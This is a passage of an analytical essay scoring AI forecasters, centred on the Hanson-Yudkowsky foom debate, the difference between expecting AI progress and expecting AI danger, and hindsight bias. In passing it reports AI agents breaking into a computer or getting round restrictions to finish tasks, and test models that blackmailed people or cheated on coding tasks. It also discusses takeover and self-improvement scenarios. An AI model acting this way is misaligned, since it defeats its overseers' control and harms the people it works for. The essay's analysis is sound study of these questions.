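| Brooks | The "next big thing" after deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Unclear; he counts large language models, which are deep learning |
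| Brooks | No widely available conversational program with long-term context and few repetitive patterns before 2025 | Unclear; ChatGPT arrived in 2022 but had a short memory |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Met on most definitions |
| Marcus | AI agents get endless hype in 2025 but stay unreliable outside narrow uses | Mostly met; they became useful for coding |
| Marcus | AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | Missed; OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion |

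The sceptics do respectably on a simple count of correct forecasts, but several of their forecasts were safer than Kokotajlo's. "Not before 2021" is right whether the event happens in 2022, in 2060 or never. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters who predict little change are often right without taking much risk. Brooks was right to be cautious about driverless cars when companies were promising them within a year or two, but his list gave a reader in 2018 much less help in anticipating language models.

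*AI 2027* and Marcus also made nearly the same forecast for agents in 2025, so that year's results can hardly show which was more accurate. A bet Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, might be a better test. They agreed on ten difficult tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. In purely financial terms, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs only about 9 percent. Marcus could therefore have accepted these terms even if he thought AI would probably succeed.

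## Right about speed, wrong about form

Kokotajlo could base *AI 2027* on language models because companies were already selling them. The arguments that made the AI risk community famous are older, and critics say they describe a kind of AI that nobody has built. According to these critics, the early writers were right that powerful AI might come within decades, but wrong about who would build it, how much compute it would need, how it would learn and how suddenly it would improve.

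The claim that the AI risk community was right about speed is generous, because some of its predicted dates were right and others were wrong. Judging whether it was wrong about form requires checking what the early writers said, because people on both sides often quote them from memory.

### The foom debate

The fullest record is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects two arguments between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The first took place in 2008 on a blog they shared, and the second in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself until it far surpassed everyone else.

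Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting this was that an AI could work on its own design. People improve their technology, but the brains doing the improving stay much the same. He compared this to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so that her gains grow in a straight line:

y = m · t

An AI that rewrites its own program is more like an owner who reinvests the interest:

dy/dt = m · y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

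He thought the real curve could be steeper still. In an extreme case such as dy/dt = e^y, the AI's ability would become infinite in finite time. He didn't claim this would literally happen, but he argued that a self-improving AI would probably either run out of improvements quickly or explode in ability, because moderate growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Hanson answered with the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improvement could let a small group get far ahead of the world, Engelbart's team had an excellent chance of doing so, yet it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders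 and users.

Yudkowsky thought the rise of humans was a better comparison. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same parts, but no chimpanzee does science, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson credited language and culture instead, because they let humans accumulate discoveries over generations.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than people remember. Hanson said there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and he thought somebody should be working on the problem. Yudkowsky did not claim to know which decade AI would arrive in.

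### The brain in the basement

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a borrowed phrase. A programming team much like the small AGI projects of the time would find some deep insights, combine them with published research, and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel later cited this as one of Yudkowsky's overconfident forecasts, although he mistakenly placed the phrase in the 2008 debate.

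The prediction about a small team is the easiest to check. OpenAI and DeepMind both began small, but they came to need enormous sums from investors and parent companies. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and no small independent project competes with them.

Yudkowsky also expected one project's improvements to stay within that project, since AI programs of the time had so little in common that one could hardly use another's parts. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many varieties and then converge on a standard design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate on LessWrong, agrees with Hanson on this point, because most leading systems now use the transformer and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text alike. The small gap between leading companies, which Lifland and Kokotajlo put at no more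 than two months at the end of 2025, also supports him.

Readers of the review disagreed about whether AI systems can trade what they have learned, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had also debated. Some pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two finished language models can't easily merge their knowledge unless they started from the same parameters. Others replied that people do transfer knowledge between models, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Methods have spread much more easily than Yudkowsky expected, but it is less clear that learned knowledge has.

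His worst miss was on compute. In December 2008 he suspected that a modern desktop computer could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, and that one from 1996 might do. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer of about that date managed a little over 10^8 instructions per second. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it produces, so such a computer would take

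2 × 1.75 × 10^11 / 10^8 = 3,500 seconds

or about an hour per fragment, even if it had enough memory. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would keep the same computer busy for roughly a hundred million years.

Yudkowsky was estimating what the best possible design would need, and GPT-3 is surely far from that, so his estimate could still turn out to be true. But it was a poor guide to the AI that people would build, and anyone who relied on it would have been very surprised by the following decade. According to the LessWrong review, the compute that researchers used for large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

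He did think compute was useful. In the same debate he imagined a slowly improving AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, and guessed that 10,000 times more compute might let it improve itself ten times faster. He also argued from evolution that more processing power brings worthwhile returns on the way to human intelligence, since brains in the human line grew about fivefold in five million years. But he underestimated how much compute researchers would need to build an AI worth speeding up.

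One commenter on the review defended the emphasis on ideas with a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 might invent the transformer a little sooner if they had today's chips, but with today's papers they would get a long way on the computers they had, or build faster ones once they knew what to run on them. This may be right, but it assumes somebody has already found the ideas. Branwen's account of neural networks suggests that researchers found many of them by trial and error, which cheap compute made possible.

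The number of insights is harder to judge. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more, each comparable to the mathematical theory of causality, to build an artificial mind, and he was confident that the number was neither one nor a thousand. Supporters can attribute most of the progress since then to the transformer and a few other simple ideas, though critics can cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. Both accounts can be true, and nobody has defined how large an idea must be to count as an insight.

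The last element is the jump. By "fast", Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. No such jump has happened. GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors arrived months or years apart, and each was useful before the next appeared. But he expected the jump only after an AI became good enough at redesigning itself, and he did not say what would happen before then. Gradual progress before that point makes a sudden jump less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

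### What Hanson got right and wrong

Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from the facts, habits and methods it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of its people and what they do, not its street plan. He thought an AI alone in a basement would have to rediscover what humanity already knows, and would stay far behind unless it could inherit that knowledge.

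Language models did inherit it, by learning from a large share of what people have written, and companies worry about running out of good text. In 2011 Hanson also said that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which describes the next ten years well.

But he was wrong about how the inheritance would happen. He admired Cyc, a project whose employees entered facts about the world by hand into a huge logical database. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He proposed replacing all the English words in such a program with random strings and seeing what it could still do. He expected that Cyc could do almost nothing beyond some simple mathematics. Yudkowsky was clearly right. Cyc still has customers, but modern AI makes no use of it.

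Hanson thought the most likely way to move human knowledge into machines was to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says this looks less likely now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. The post describes Christiano as the new leader of the gradual side, so critics of a sudden takeoff no longer have to defend Hanson's scenario.

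He was most wrong about generality and dates. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), recorded nine months before GPT-3, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He thought the excitement of the time resembled earlier booms, which also had impressive demonstrations. He also thought intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general. Soon afterwards, companies were using a single network to translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

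Hanson's date hasn't resolved, but we can roughly estimate his score if human-level AI arrives by 2030. He gave an example in which human-level AI takes two centuries on average and arrives without warning. That implies a 1 in 200 chance each year, or about 5 percent over the eleven years from the end of 2019 to the end of 2030. He thought even this rate was too high, because he expected progress to come in small steps and researchers to see the end approaching. If human-level AI does arrive by 2030, his log score will therefore be worse than −2.9.

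The review concludes that Hanson's predictions did slightly better overall, because someone who believed him would have been less surprised by what happened than someone who believed Yudkowsky. That seems fair for compute and shared designs, but the overall result depends on which questions are chosen, as it did for Anna and Bruno. A reader in 2008 who mainly wanted to know whether to prepare for powerful AI within a few decades would have done better to listen to Yudkowsky.

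A fairly simple learning program then became general by absorbing an enormous amount of human content, which neither man had described. Yudkowsky had claimed since 2008 that an AI able to replace a person in one demanding job could also learn many others, and he later said that GPT-3 had vindicated him on this even more than he expected. The reviewer searched the debate and found no clear prediction that a *simple* design would be so general. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go in days without studying human games, as evidence that AI could discard human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow programs that do without it. DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and language models need human text even more.

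### "No fan of neurons"

People often say that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks. They mainly cite "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a blog post he published on 17 November 2008, five days after Hanson opened the debate. Connectionism was the older name for research on neural networks, and logical AI represented knowledge as symbols and rules. According to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the two are just different designs out of many possible ones.

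In the post, Yudkowsky mostly mocked the way people promoted neural networks. He attacked the argument that neural networks would succeed because logical AI had failed. He noted that networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, but said that no conclusion followed from this. He praised backpropagation as clever and useful, and thought the old logical systems would not become intelligent even on a computer the size of the Moon.

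However, in the comments he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts". His defenders point out that he was replying to someone who posted as Marvin Minsky, a famous critic of early neural networks, and that the networks of 2008 were very different from today's. They think he was attacking a bad inference, that a program will share the brain's intelligence because it resembles the brain in one respect. His critics answer that he also ridiculed hopes for neural networks in other posts from those years, and they question whether someone who expected the deep learning revolution would have written any of this.

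The critics have the stronger argument, though their conclusion is modest. Yudkowsky didn't say that neural networks could never produce AGI, but nothing he published singled them out as the likely route. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) had summarised both positions for a mailing list, so he had ten years to form a view. He has since conceded a closely related mistake. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking more transformer layers would take AI, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

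Some defenders suggest he may have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet for safety reasons. He could have published a coded statement and revealed its meaning later, which would have proved he made the forecast without helping anyone build the technology. Without such evidence, nobody can credit him with the forecast.

Yudkowsky also objected that neural networks are opaque. In a 2008 book chapter, he wrote that users have no idea how the networks reach decisions, and that the people improving them were not thinking about long-term safety. He feared that the world would end up with powerful, widely available techniques that nobody could make safe without redoing decades of research. This is an impressive description of a problem that safety researchers now face, but he was warning about what might happen and gave no probability that neural networks would be the technique in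 question.

### Designed agents and trained models

The same chapter described the AI that Yudkowsky wanted people to build. It would rewrite itself repeatedly while exactly preserving its original goal, so its designers would have to understand the goal and the program in mathematical detail. Critics sometimes overlook that he offered this as a recipe for safe AI, not as a forecast of what careless people would do.

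Still, the basement scenario, like the recipe, assumes that people write a program which then improves by editing its own code. A language model has very little code worth editing. Its abilities are in billions of parameters adjusted by training, and improving them substantially means another expensive round of training. An AI therefore needs data centres and time to become cleverer, and other people would notice it using them.

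The first chatbots also differed from the goal-directed agents described in early writing about AI risk. They predicted text, answered questions and had no obvious aim beyond the conversation. The difference has shrunk since companies began giving models tools and training them by trial and error to complete long tasks. But these newer models are still first trained on human text, and nobody gives them a single formula to maximise.

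### Whether understanding values was the hard part

Early writing on AI risk often used stories about wishes. In one that Yudkowsky published in 2007, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother far away from a burning building, and the machine blows the building up, which throws her body clear. The lesson was that people care about too many things for anyone to list.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened this lesson. When asked whether the explosion was a good way to rescue the mother, GPT-4 gives the answer an ordinary person would. Developers can also use such a model to score another AI's plans. Barnett thought that if the difficulty was writing down what people value in a form a computer can use, it had turned out to be much easier than MIRI's writing implied.

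Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. They had expected it to understand human values very well, as a con man understands his victim's, and thought the hard part would be making it act on them. MIRI's writers had said this years before GPT-4, so they did not invent the argument afterwards.

Barnett had anticipated the reply. He distinguished between an AI understanding human values, people having a usable measure of those values, and an AI caring about them. His claim was about the measure. MIRI had plainly expected AI to understand human values, and getting an AI to care about them remains an unsolved problem.

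I think Barnett is right that something unexpected happened, and that it has to do with timing. If AI had jumped from stupid to superhuman in a week, nobody would have had a harmless program that understood values well enough to help with safety. Gradual progress produced one before anything superhuman existed. Such a program is useful, but it doesn't solve the larger problem. If it is used to score a powerful AI's plans, the AI's search for high scores may turn up plans that exploit the program's mistakes, and even accurate scores don't by themselves give that AI human goals.

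### Does the form matter?

Defenders say that most of these errors don't affect the core argument, which is that a machine far more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, could take control of the future, and that nobody knows how to give it the right goals. That argument doesn't depend on AI being built in a basement, on a desktop computer or from handwritten code. Yudkowsky's case for early dates was also flexible about the method, since in his reply to Cotra he allowed for AI to arrive through either deep learning or whatever replaced it.

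The defence works for the claim that AI could be dangerous, but it is weaker for the claim that people had to start work decades in advance. In the 2019 interview Hanson explained that the foom argument had been the reason to hurry. If AI may appear suddenly at an unknown time and nobody can influence it afterwards, people have to act beforehand. If it improves gradually and visibly, they can wait for concrete problems to appear and fix them then, when they will know more. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

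His comparison looks poor now, because useful safety research on real models was under way within a few years of the interview. But his general point holds. Someone who no longer expects a sudden jump needs another reason for urgency, such as competition between companies or the difficulty of noticing that an AI is deceiving its makers. Many people in the community have made this change, and their arguments need to be judged separately from the older ones.

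A flexible argument should also get less credit for a correct prediction. If a view is compatible with neural networks, handwritten programs, and either sudden or gradual progress, observing any one of them does little to confirm it.

### AI that works on AI

The feedback loop, in which AI speeds up work on AI, is the most important part of the older picture to receive new evidence. METR guessed that AI had caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Hanson's comparisons gave little reason to expect this by 2026, while Yudkowsky had made AI's work on AI central to his argument eighteen years earlier.

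Whether the loop can sustain itself is another matter. Yudkowsky compared it to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases particles that may split others. Suppose, as a simplification, that people working alone produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit of progress makes AI helpful enough to add k more. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, research settles down at twice its old speed and accelerates no further. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A stable loop with k at about 0.41 would produce exactly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and his co-authors calculated, but so would the first moments of a loop with k at 1.1. One measurement of speed can't tell them apart. A second or third that kept rising, without a matching rise in staff and compute, would be much better evidence.

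So far nobody has found such a self-sustaining acceleration. The speed-up has taken months rather than weeks, and it is happening in a large company whose staff still use AI mainly as an assistant. Experiments also need chips, so an AI that thinks of a better training method in a second may have to wait weeks for the results of testing it. These facts fit Hanson's gradual, expensive version of progress better than the idea of an AI rapidly improving itself in a basement over a weekend.

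At Jane Street, Hanson said that most software is "socially compliant", and joked that he wouldn't want to buy any that behaved like a wild chimpanzee and occasionally smashed things. He expected customers' preferences to keep AI well behaved. Agents that exceed their authority, by breaking into a computer or getting around a restriction to finish a task, are evidence against this, because companies have strong reasons to prevent such behavior and evidently couldn't.

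The breach is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's picture. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, or training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks without penalising shortcuts. Neither explanation requires a lasting goal that the agent would defend against correction. To distinguish them from such a goal, investigators would have to check whether the agent pursues the same end across unrelated tasks, hides what it is doing and resists attempts to change it. The early writers predicted that a sufficiently capable AI would do all three, but a single breach need not involve any of them.

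The table sorts the main elements of both men's expectations. "Untested" means that the conditions for a fair test have not yet occurred.

| Element | Who expected it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One AI able to learn many kinds of work | Yudkowsky | Right |
| AI speeds up research on AI | Yudkowsky | Right, if METR's estimate holds |
| Cyc's hand-entered facts lead nowhere | Yudkowsky | Right |
| A small team with private insights gets there first | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far |
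| Little compute needed | Yudkowsky | Wrong for every method anyone has found |
| Improvements stay inside one project | Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong |
| AI can do without human knowledge | Yudkowsky | Right for Go, wrong for language models |
| A jump to superhuman ability within weeks | Yudkowsky | Untested; progress has been gradual up to now |
| A highly capable AI understands human values but doesn't adopt them | Yudkowsky | Understanding right; the rest untested |
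| Human content and cheap hardware matter most | Hanson | Right |
| AI designs converge and methods spread | Hanson | Right |
| Copies of human brains come first | Hanson | Wrong so far |
| Intelligence needs many specialised tools | Hanson | Mostly wrong |
| Human-level AI at least a century away | Hanson | Untested, but increasingly unlikely |

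## Dismissing the danger is not the same as dismissing the progress

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he also saw little reason to hurry on AI safety. These are separate opinions, though people often assume that anyone who called the danger far-fetched must have failed to see AI coming. Someone can expect human-level AI soon and still think it will be safe, or fear it without expecting it until 2150.

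Any estimate of catastrophe by a given date combines the two opinions:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by then) × P(catastrophe, if powerful AI exists by then)

Suppose Carla gives powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. David gives it only a 2 percent chance of arriving, but a 45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall risk at 0.9 percent, and both might tell a journalist that the danger is remote. If powerful AI arrives early, Carla's estimate rises to 1 percent and David's rises to 45 percent. We need to know which of the two probabilities someone thought was small before we count an old quotation about danger against them.

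### Four combinations

The table lists a person as expecting fast progress if they thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by about 2050. The division between high and low danger is rougher because few people gave a number for the danger.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| **High danger** | Legg, 2011: median of 2028, and AI is the "number 1 risk for this century". Hinton, 2023: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with a serious risk of extinction | A small donor to the Singularity Institute, 2011: median of 2150, but worth paying to prevent a disaster |
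| **Low danger** | Moravec, 1978: machines might equal humans in about a decade, and replacing us would be no catastrophe. Nilsson, 2012: median of 2050, and a 0.01% chance of extinction this century | Bentley, 2012: AI is nowhere near as clever as a frog, and there will be no real risk for a very long time |

Hinton has since put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent within three decades, according to Fortune (2026). Moravec is in the bottom row only because, unlike most of us, he would not call a takeover by machines a catastrophe.

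Few well-known writers belong in the slow, high-danger cell, perhaps because people who think a danger is a century away seldom write about it. Many ordinary LessWrong readers may have belonged there in 2011, when their median date for the singularity was 2080. People can also worry about AI without having short timelines. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes only a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic there replies that even 1 percent is too high, because language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. This objection is about progress and doesn't settle how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

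Nilsson's answers to Kruel show that someone can expect rapid progress and still see little danger. He thought a human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of making itself massively superhuman within days, and a 90 percent chance within five years. Some readers of the interview could not see how this fitted with his 0.01 percent estimate for extinction. He measured superhuman intelligence by how well machines did people's jobs, so he may have been imagining an excellent workforce rather than something that could outwit humanity.

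Nilsson thought too few people were aware of the risks, and wanted spending on safety to start immediately and grow enormously as AGI came closer, but he considered nuclear terrorism and global warming greater dangers this century. He also said that Hinton and Andrew Ng, among others, were on the right track with their research on learning, in the same year that AlexNet made neural networks famous. He didn't miss deep learning, so his 0.01 percent estimate is not proof that experts did.

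David Plaisted, in the same set of interviews, was more like the David in the example. He was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems in AI seemed so difficult. Rapid progress removes that reason for not worrying, while Nilsson's reason mostly still holds.

### Andrew Ng and Mars

Ng made the best-known dismissal of AI risk when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he also saw the value of large neural networks early. In 2010, according to TIME's *Andrew Ng*, he proposed that Google train them on vast amounts of data and suggested that this could lead to AGI. Google accepted, and he founded Google Brain. In an interview reposted as Feedbagel's *Andrew Ng*, he recalls a very senior person warning him that the project would harm his career, apparently because inventing better designs seemed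 more promising than scaling up.

Ng gave a fuller version of the Mars comparison in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said AI might turn evil hundreds or perhaps thousands of years from now, too far away for him to work on productively. When the interviewer asked whether AI might be sentient in forty years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people.

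He repeated the comparison for years. That December, Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) quotes him comparing worries about "general AI", rather than killer robots, to worries about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He used the comparison again in March 2016, the week AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he was much more concerned about unemployment. A year later he told Lynch (2017) that he could hardly think of an industry AI wouldn't transform within several years.

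So Ng expected large neural networks to change the economy quickly, but thought human-level AI was distant. He belongs in the low-danger row, and his column depends on whether we mean progress in economic impact or progress toward human-level AI.

*Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) treats the remark as outdated after a few years of AI research. This mistake is common, and Ng's wording makes it easy to make. His "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil, and a chatbot can write good essays without turning evil. The quotation also doesn't show that he underestimated neural networks, since he had staked part of his career on them.

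But progress does weaken his reason for ignoring the danger, which was that it was far away. In February 2026 he still thought AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, but decades are a much weaker excuse than centuries for not starting work. In The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), he gives a different reason for doubt, which is that AI companies promote "science-fiction scenarios" of extinction to make their technology sound powerful. That could explain some companies' warnings, but not why Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried long before any AI laboratory had a product to advertise.

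### Yann LeCun's two records

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. People who say that experts missed AI's progress often quote him, and some of his statements about language models count against him.

Yann LeCun correctly expected that machines could learn well by filling in missing information, but he was wrong about where this would succeed first. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2022, he called the approach "our best shot" at building intelligent machines. He said it had already worked extremely well for language, but that the most intelligent systems still had less common sense than a house cat. He hoped that machines would learn how the world works by predicting what happens next in videos. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says it surprised him that such a simple kind of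 prediction works so well for text, and that video has turned out to be much harder.

ChatGPT's success did not persuade LeCun that language models would lead to human-level AI. He has said they can't reason in any reasonable sense of the word and can't plan in a hierarchical way (PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*). Gary Marcus complains in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun dismissed these same criticisms when Marcus made them.

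LeCun's claim about planning looks wrong now that AI agents finish programming tasks that take people many hours. But he doesn't consider a system a pure language model if it generates many possible answers and selects the best. Companies have added other methods to language models, so his forecast is as hard to score as Yudkowsky's guess about scaling ChatGPT.

LeCun's views on AI's danger are separate from his views on its progress. In June 2023 he said that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though it would take "years if not decades", and that the idea of it escaping our control was "preposterously ridiculous" (Digital Trends). People who quote only the remark about control as a failed forecast of progress leave out his actual forecast. That forecast, "years if not decades", is too vague to put him in either column of the table.

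His reasons for dismissing the danger have little to do with timelines. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies and doesn't come from intelligence. He says orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, have no such desire. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet airliners. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process.

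The point about orangutans addresses only part of the case for worry. An AI could find money, computers and freedom from interference useful for almost any goal, whether or not it enjoyed power. LeCun replies that designers can build in objectives the AI cannot violate. Whether they can is the central question about danger, and his record on language models can't settle it.

He also says that he and Hinton disagree because Hinton credits language models with more intelligence than he does and is more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI. On this account, progress led Hinton to take the danger seriously, but only because Hinton already believed that a more intelligent machine would want to take over.

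### Low danger without slow progress

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue against the danger without relying on AI being far away. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and were answering a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their essay gives no date for superintelligence, so it belongs in the low-danger row but in neither column. "Low" is relative, since Barnett has elsewhere put the chance of doom this century at under 20 percent, compared with the more than 80 percent he attributes to several people at MIRI.

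Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI may produce desires that nobody intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and they ended up liking ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every parameter directly. They think this makes training more like bringing up a child, who will probably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does.

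They also examine the evidence for "alien drives" in the book's online appendix, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and consider this behaviour all too human. But showing that AI's motives are human-like does not seem enough to show that they are safe. As one reader replied, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Their main complaint is that the theory of doom makes no predictions that anyone can check before the catastrophe. If we should expect friendly chatbots whether or not superintelligence would kill us, then seeing them isn't evidence either way. The same problem applies to their own side, because friendly chatbots can't show that superintelligence will be safe unless the danger would already be visible by now.

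Fast progress also doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. Rising test scores are equally compatible with Barnett's view and Yudkowsky's, because both expect AI to become extremely capable. But speed does matter to one argument by Barnett and his co-authors. They expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, finding faults and correcting them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If each serious fault takes six months to find and correct, developers get ten attempts when AI takes five years to go from easily controlled to uncontrollable, but only two when it takes one year. Faster progress therefore makes their solution harder to carry out, but it doesn't show that AI has dangerous goals.

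### From accuracy to trust

Supporters of the community can still argue that its accuracy about progress is a reason to trust its views on danger. They can say that people who correctly predicted what larger networks would do, when many others got it wrong, must understand something about how these systems work, and that this understanding should help them predict how more powerful systems will behave.

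The strength of this argument depends on how much understanding AI helps people judge the danger. Suppose a good record raises our confidence that a forecaster understands AI from 50 to 90 percent. If people who understand AI judge the danger correctly 90 percent of the time, and everyone else 50 percent, our confidence in her judgement of the danger should rise from 70 to 86 percent. But if understanding AI raises accuracy about danger only from 50 to 60 percent, the same record should raise our confidence only from 55 to 59 percent.

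Skill at forecasting AI progress probably helps only a little in forecasting catastrophe. Trends in compute and test scores help a great deal in predicting next year's test scores. But to predict a catastrophe, someone also has to judge what goals training produces, whether developers would notice a problem, and how well governments and companies would respond. These questions require different evidence, and much less of it exists.

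Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all backed neural networks early, and Ng bet on making them larger, but they disagree about the danger. Hinton and Bengio think extinction is a serious possibility, while LeCun and Ng do not, so their success with deep learning can't settle who is right. LeCun's later forecasts about language models were worse than Amodei's, which is a fair reason to prefer Amodei on that subject. But LeCun's case for safety depends on how people design AI and what goals it will have.

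Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to credit those who predicted it, and each year of survival is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave extinction a small yearly chance. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

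The 2022 forecasting tournament offers the most direct evidence, and it found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about AI risk. This counts against a strong link in either direction, but it can't rule out a modest one. Luck affects any score based on 38 questions, and it makes a real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If the true correlation were 0.3 and reliability were 25 percent, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.15. With 169 participants, they could barely distinguish that from zero.

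The participants were also unusually good forecasters. A sample of educated members of the public scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile, so the result mostly compares skilled people with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible. It hopes to learn, when more questions resolve in 2030, whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on that risk.

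Forecasts of harmful abilities and behaviour, such as whether AI models will hide their actions from developers or help someone make a weapon, would be a better test than forecasts of mathematics scores. A few such forecasts exist. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were mostly worried about AI but still underestimated how soon it would give useful help with weapons.

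## How selective memory shapes the record

Much of the evidence about who predicted deep learning's progress consists of remarks that people remembered and chose to repeat, whereas organisers of forecasting tournaments keep every answer. Both supporters and critics of the AI risk community select from those remarks after learning how things turned out.

### Knowing the outcome

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) described three experiments in which Israeli students judged how likely past events had been. In one, students read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told a different ending, three of which were false. Everyone then gave probabilities for all four endings.

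English-speaking students who hadn't read how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, compared with 57 percent among those who had read that the British won. Students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas won gave that ending 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who hadn't read an ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every comparison, students who had read that an ending happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

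Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. Those who thought the British had won gave great weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp defeats, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered it rather unimportant.

Fischhoff then gave 80 students an ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

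People also misremember their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth found in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people gave probabilities in advance for events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

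Hindsight bias is probably real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The main results of the two failures are worded almost identically, so they may come from the same experiment.

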